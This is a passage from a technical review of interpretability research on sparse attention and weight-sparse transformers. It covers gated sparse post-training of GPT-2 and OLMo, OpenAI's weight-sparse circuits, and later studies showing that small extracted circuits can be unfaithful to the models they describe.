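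The study gives a reason to test grouped-query attention, but only weak evidence that it makes models easier to read. Venkatesh notes that isolating its effect would require comparing matched models trained with and without it.

### Penalizing connections

Sparse post-training changes an existing model, which avoids the problem of comparing two families. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained models further while penalizing every connection between two tokens. They gave each connection a gate that is either open or closed:

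weight = gate × softmax weight

Each gate opens with probability sigmoid(query · key). The weights are not rescaled after gating, so if the softmax weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11 and only the first gate is open, the final weights are 0.79, 0 and 0. If all the gates are closed, the head outputs exactly zero.

Training then minimizes the expected number of open gates, under the condition that the model's loss stays below a target:

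minimize Σ sigmoid(query · key), subject to loss ≤ target

The penalty automatically strengthens while the loss is below the target and weakens when the loss goes above it. An additional term keeps the predictions close to those of the original model.

This method keeps softmax but lets the final weights sum to anything from zero to one, rather than exactly one. It also makes the overall level of the scores matter, because lowering all the scores at a position by the same amount leaves the softmax weights unchanged but closes more of the gates. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effects of sparsity from those of changing the normalization.

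Draye and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and OLMo-7B. They allowed the loss to rise slightly, from 3.48 to 3.50 in GPT-2 and from 2.25 to 2.29 in OLMo, raising perplexity by about 2 and 4 percent. GPT-2 kept 0.22 percent of its connections and OLMo kept 0.44 percent. In a text of 64 tokens, a GPT-2 head has 2,080 possible connections, so about five stayed open on average. Training on one GPU took a week for GPT-2 and two weeks for OLMo.

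The first token also largely stopped being a sink. In the original GPT-2, it receives much of the attention weight throughout the later layers. In the sparse version, it receives weight mainly in the first three of 12 layers and almost none in the last seven. This fits the no-op account, since a head with closed gates doesn't need a sink. But the penalty also applies to connections to the first token, so it would discourage sinks in any case.

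### How the sparse model finds an opposite

Draye and colleagues used patching to rank heads and connections. They then counted how many of the highest-ranked ones they had to keep to preserve 90 percent of the model's preference for the right answer. For copying a sequence of letters, GPT-2 needed 61 heads before the sparse training and nine after. On other tasks, including the names task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

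Their most detailed example is the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", which the model should complete with "small". They traced how the model processes it with a cross-layer transcoder, a trained substitute for the feed-forward layers that expresses their outputs as sums of a few recognizable features. One group of features responds to words about size, another to words about opposition and a third to quoted text.

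In the sparse model, five late heads carry 80 percent of the effect of the "large" features on the word "small". All five work in parallel, reading from the position of "large" and writing to the last position. Features for both size and opposition shape the keys at "large", while features for quoted text shape the queries at the last position. The value and output matrices then turn the representation of "large" into something close to "small". In the original model, more than 40 heads carry this effect, and researchers would have to explain each one.

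This circuit may look simple partly because of the cross-layer transcoder used to find it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small model with a known mechanism, that these transcoders can rewrite a multi-step process as a sum of one-step processes. Such an error would produce results like the five heads working in parallel here. The difference from the original model is harder to attribute to the transcoder, because Draye and colleagues trained the same type for each version.

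### Does the sparse model explain the original?

For the names task and a year-comparison task, about 40 to 50 percent of the most important heads were the same before and after sparse training. But only 5 to 10 percent of the sparse model's individual connections were among the strongest in the corresponding original head, compared with 2 to 5 percent for randomly paired heads.

The training therefore moved much of the computation to new places, as well as removing unimportant connections from the existing circuit. Draye and colleagues say they weren't trying to preserve the original circuit. The five heads explain how the sparse GPT-2 finds an opposite, but are at most a hint about how the original does it.

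That matters less if people use the sparse model instead of the original. The sparse OLMo stayed close to the original on most benchmarks. In preliminary tests with a context of 8,192 tokens, a sparse 1-billion-parameter Llama model also retrieved hidden information about as accurately as a dense one (91.9 versus 91.8 percent on one of the two). But an auditor studying a model already in use would need separate evidence that both versions work the same way.

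### Transformers with few nonzero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) made the whole network sparse instead of only the attention between tokens. They trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest parameters in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 was nonzero.

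They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed loss when everything outside the circuit was replaced with its average activation. These circuits are much finer than sets of heads, because each node is a single neuron or a single coordinate of a query, key, value or residual-stream vector, and each edge is one nonzero parameter connecting two nodes. The sparse models' circuits had about a sixteenth as many edges as those of dense models with the same pretraining loss.

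The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early feed-forward layer computes two numbers for each token. The first is positive for any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first number as its key and the second as its value. Because the query is nearly constant, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The key and the value have the separate roles that Elhage and colleagues described, but here each is a single number.

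Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, for both training and use. GPUs are fastest when they multiply dense blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units that do this have about 16 times the throughput of the general-purpose ones, but scattered zeros prevent sparse models from using them efficiently. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a special model is a downside, but one the researchers accept because the circuits are so clean.

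They also tried to connect sparse models to ordinary ones by training a sparse model together with "bridges", which translate between its internal vectors and those of an existing dense model. When they changed the quotation-mark type in the sparse model and translated that change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second example, about colons in code, worked less well. The results are preliminary, but this method tests whether a sparse model explains a dense one more directly than comparing lists of important heads does.

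### A sink term as a threshold

Some of these models have a sink term in the softmax denominator. Gao and colleagues found that the term made attention circuits cleaner and hardly changed the loss. The quotation-mark model has no sink term, but in another model the term is part of the computation.

This model predicts whether a Python list closes with one bracket or two. Its first attention head has queries close to zero, so all the scores are nearly equal and softmax averages over the text. The head's value marks open brackets, so the average measures how deeply the list is nested. Over ten tokens, one open bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2.

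A second head uses this number as its query to distinguish flat lists from nested ones. In a flat list, the scores stay far below the sink term, which takes nearly all the weight, so the head outputs almost nothing. In a nested list, the scores rise far above the sink term and the head becomes active. Under plain softmax, the model would need an ordinary sink for the same effect. Someone who looked only at how the tokens rank against each other would miss this step.

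The circuit also predicts the model's mistakes. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the complete model fails on longer lists, as do dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list causes the opposite error, making the sparse model treat a flat list as nested. Correctly predicting errors on new inputs is better evidence for an explanation than a circuit with few edges.

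To get this simplified description, Gao and colleagues removed some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. The six main coordinates have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the omitted parts have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to find this circuit without knowing the task in advance.

### Small circuits that mislead

Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment with models trained on simple stories. Here too, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. Drori also found several cases where the circuits did not describe what the models really did.

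One test used a nonsense task: output "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 percent accuracy. A sensible task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes. So the search can assemble a small circuit even for a task the model presumably never learned.

In another case, the original model's head that finds the pronoun attends strongly to the name. The extracted circuit contains no queries or keys, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the text. The circuit still gives the right answer because the only values left in it are large on names and tiny elsewhere, but it leaves out the attention pattern that a reader would most want to explain.

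Drori also extracted circuits for a task in which the model must choose the pronoun that matches the first of two names. The extraction used only sentences with one male and one female name. On sentences with two names of the same gender, the complete model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability near zero, apparently because they had learned a shortcut, such as choosing the gender opposite to that of the second name. The runs differed only in their random starting points and the order of the data.

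These failures concern the search for circuits more than the sparse training itself. Drori also replaced removed nodes with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages. Using zeros gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes a similar trade-off. Methods that learn which parts to remove usually find smaller circuits, but the results depend on settings such as the learning rate.

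Layer normalization makes the problem worse. Removing nodes shrinks a token's vector, and the normalization scales up whatever is left, so a few nodes can produce an effect that would otherwise require many. When Drori fixed the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, corrected for this effect in image models with 70 or 90 percent of their weights removed. The circuits for recognizing a class of object had about three times fewer weights after 70 percent removal and nine times fewer after 90 percent, because the whole model had fewer weights. They had slightly more nodes than the original model's circuits. Zhang compared circuits that reproduced their own model's decisions equally well, and trained a dense model further as a control. That extra training alone made circuits slightly larger.

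The counts in these studies measure different things:

| Study | What it counts | Stopping point | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venkatesh | heads or groups of heads to disable | 80% damage | 1–6 with shared keys, 2–135 without |
| Draye and colleagues | heads to keep | 90% of the preference | 1.4–4.5 times fewer (6.8 for copying) |
| Draye and colleagues | connections to keep | 90% of the preference | 5.4–97 times fewer |
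| Gao and colleagues | nonzero weights to keep | equal task loss | about 16 times fewer |
| Zhang | nodes to keep | equal agreement with the model | slightly more |

Zhang's result is a reason to be cautious about the 97-fold reduction in connections. Draye and colleagues had already removed more than 99 percent of all connections, so a circuit was bound to contain fewer. The number of heads is a better measure because the sparse model still has all of its heads, and by that count the improvement is much smaller. Comparing the sparse model with a dense model trained further without the penalty would show how much of the improvement comes from sparsity.

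Another test supports weight sparsity without relying on circuit size. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights and had a language model write a rule for where each one mattered. A weight passed if its rule still worked on new text. In two sparse models, 15 and 10 percent of the nonzero weights passed, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two dense ones. Most weights in the sparse models still had no simple description. The test also covered only feed-forward layers, so it doesn't show that attention became easier to read.

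### Sparsity for reading and sparsity for speed

Models such as MiniMax's M3 use sparse attention for a different purpose, to skip the computation for most earlier tokens. Draye and colleagues compute every score before deciding which gates to close, so their method saves no arithmetic, and their optimized code runs slightly less efficiently than FlashAttention. Gao and colleagues' method made their models far slower.

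The purpose of sparse attention affects which connections remain. Some fast designs restrict a head to a fixed pattern, such as a window of recent tokens. The designer chooses this pattern, so it doesn't show which tokens the model learned to attend to. Other fast designs keep the k highest-scoring tokens for each query. Even with k = 1, every token would keep a connection, while the sparse GPT-2 has about five connections for a whole 64-token text. A head that applies softmax to only the selected tokens still needs a sink, a sink term or a gate to switch off.

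k is also likely to be too large for a person reading the model. A fast model that selects 2,000 of 100,000 tokens removes 98 percent of the connections but leaves 2,000 to explain for every query. The circuit studies of sparse models described here didn't include such a model, so their results don't carry over to M3 or to the recent hybrids that use sparse attention.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) draw the same distinction in *Sparse Transformer*, pointing out that sparse attention and mixture-of-experts layers save computation without making the active parts respond to a single concept. In their own small model, trained on children's stories, at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer can be active for any one token. Given only a short description of a neuron, a language model could tell where it was active with 87 percent accuracy, compared with 61 percent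 for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing. Circuits of at most 50 neurons reproduced the model's prediction in 14 of 15 further examples. This model has no special attention rule, so comparisons of circuits in softmax, sigmoid and linear models should also hold the feed-forward layers constant.
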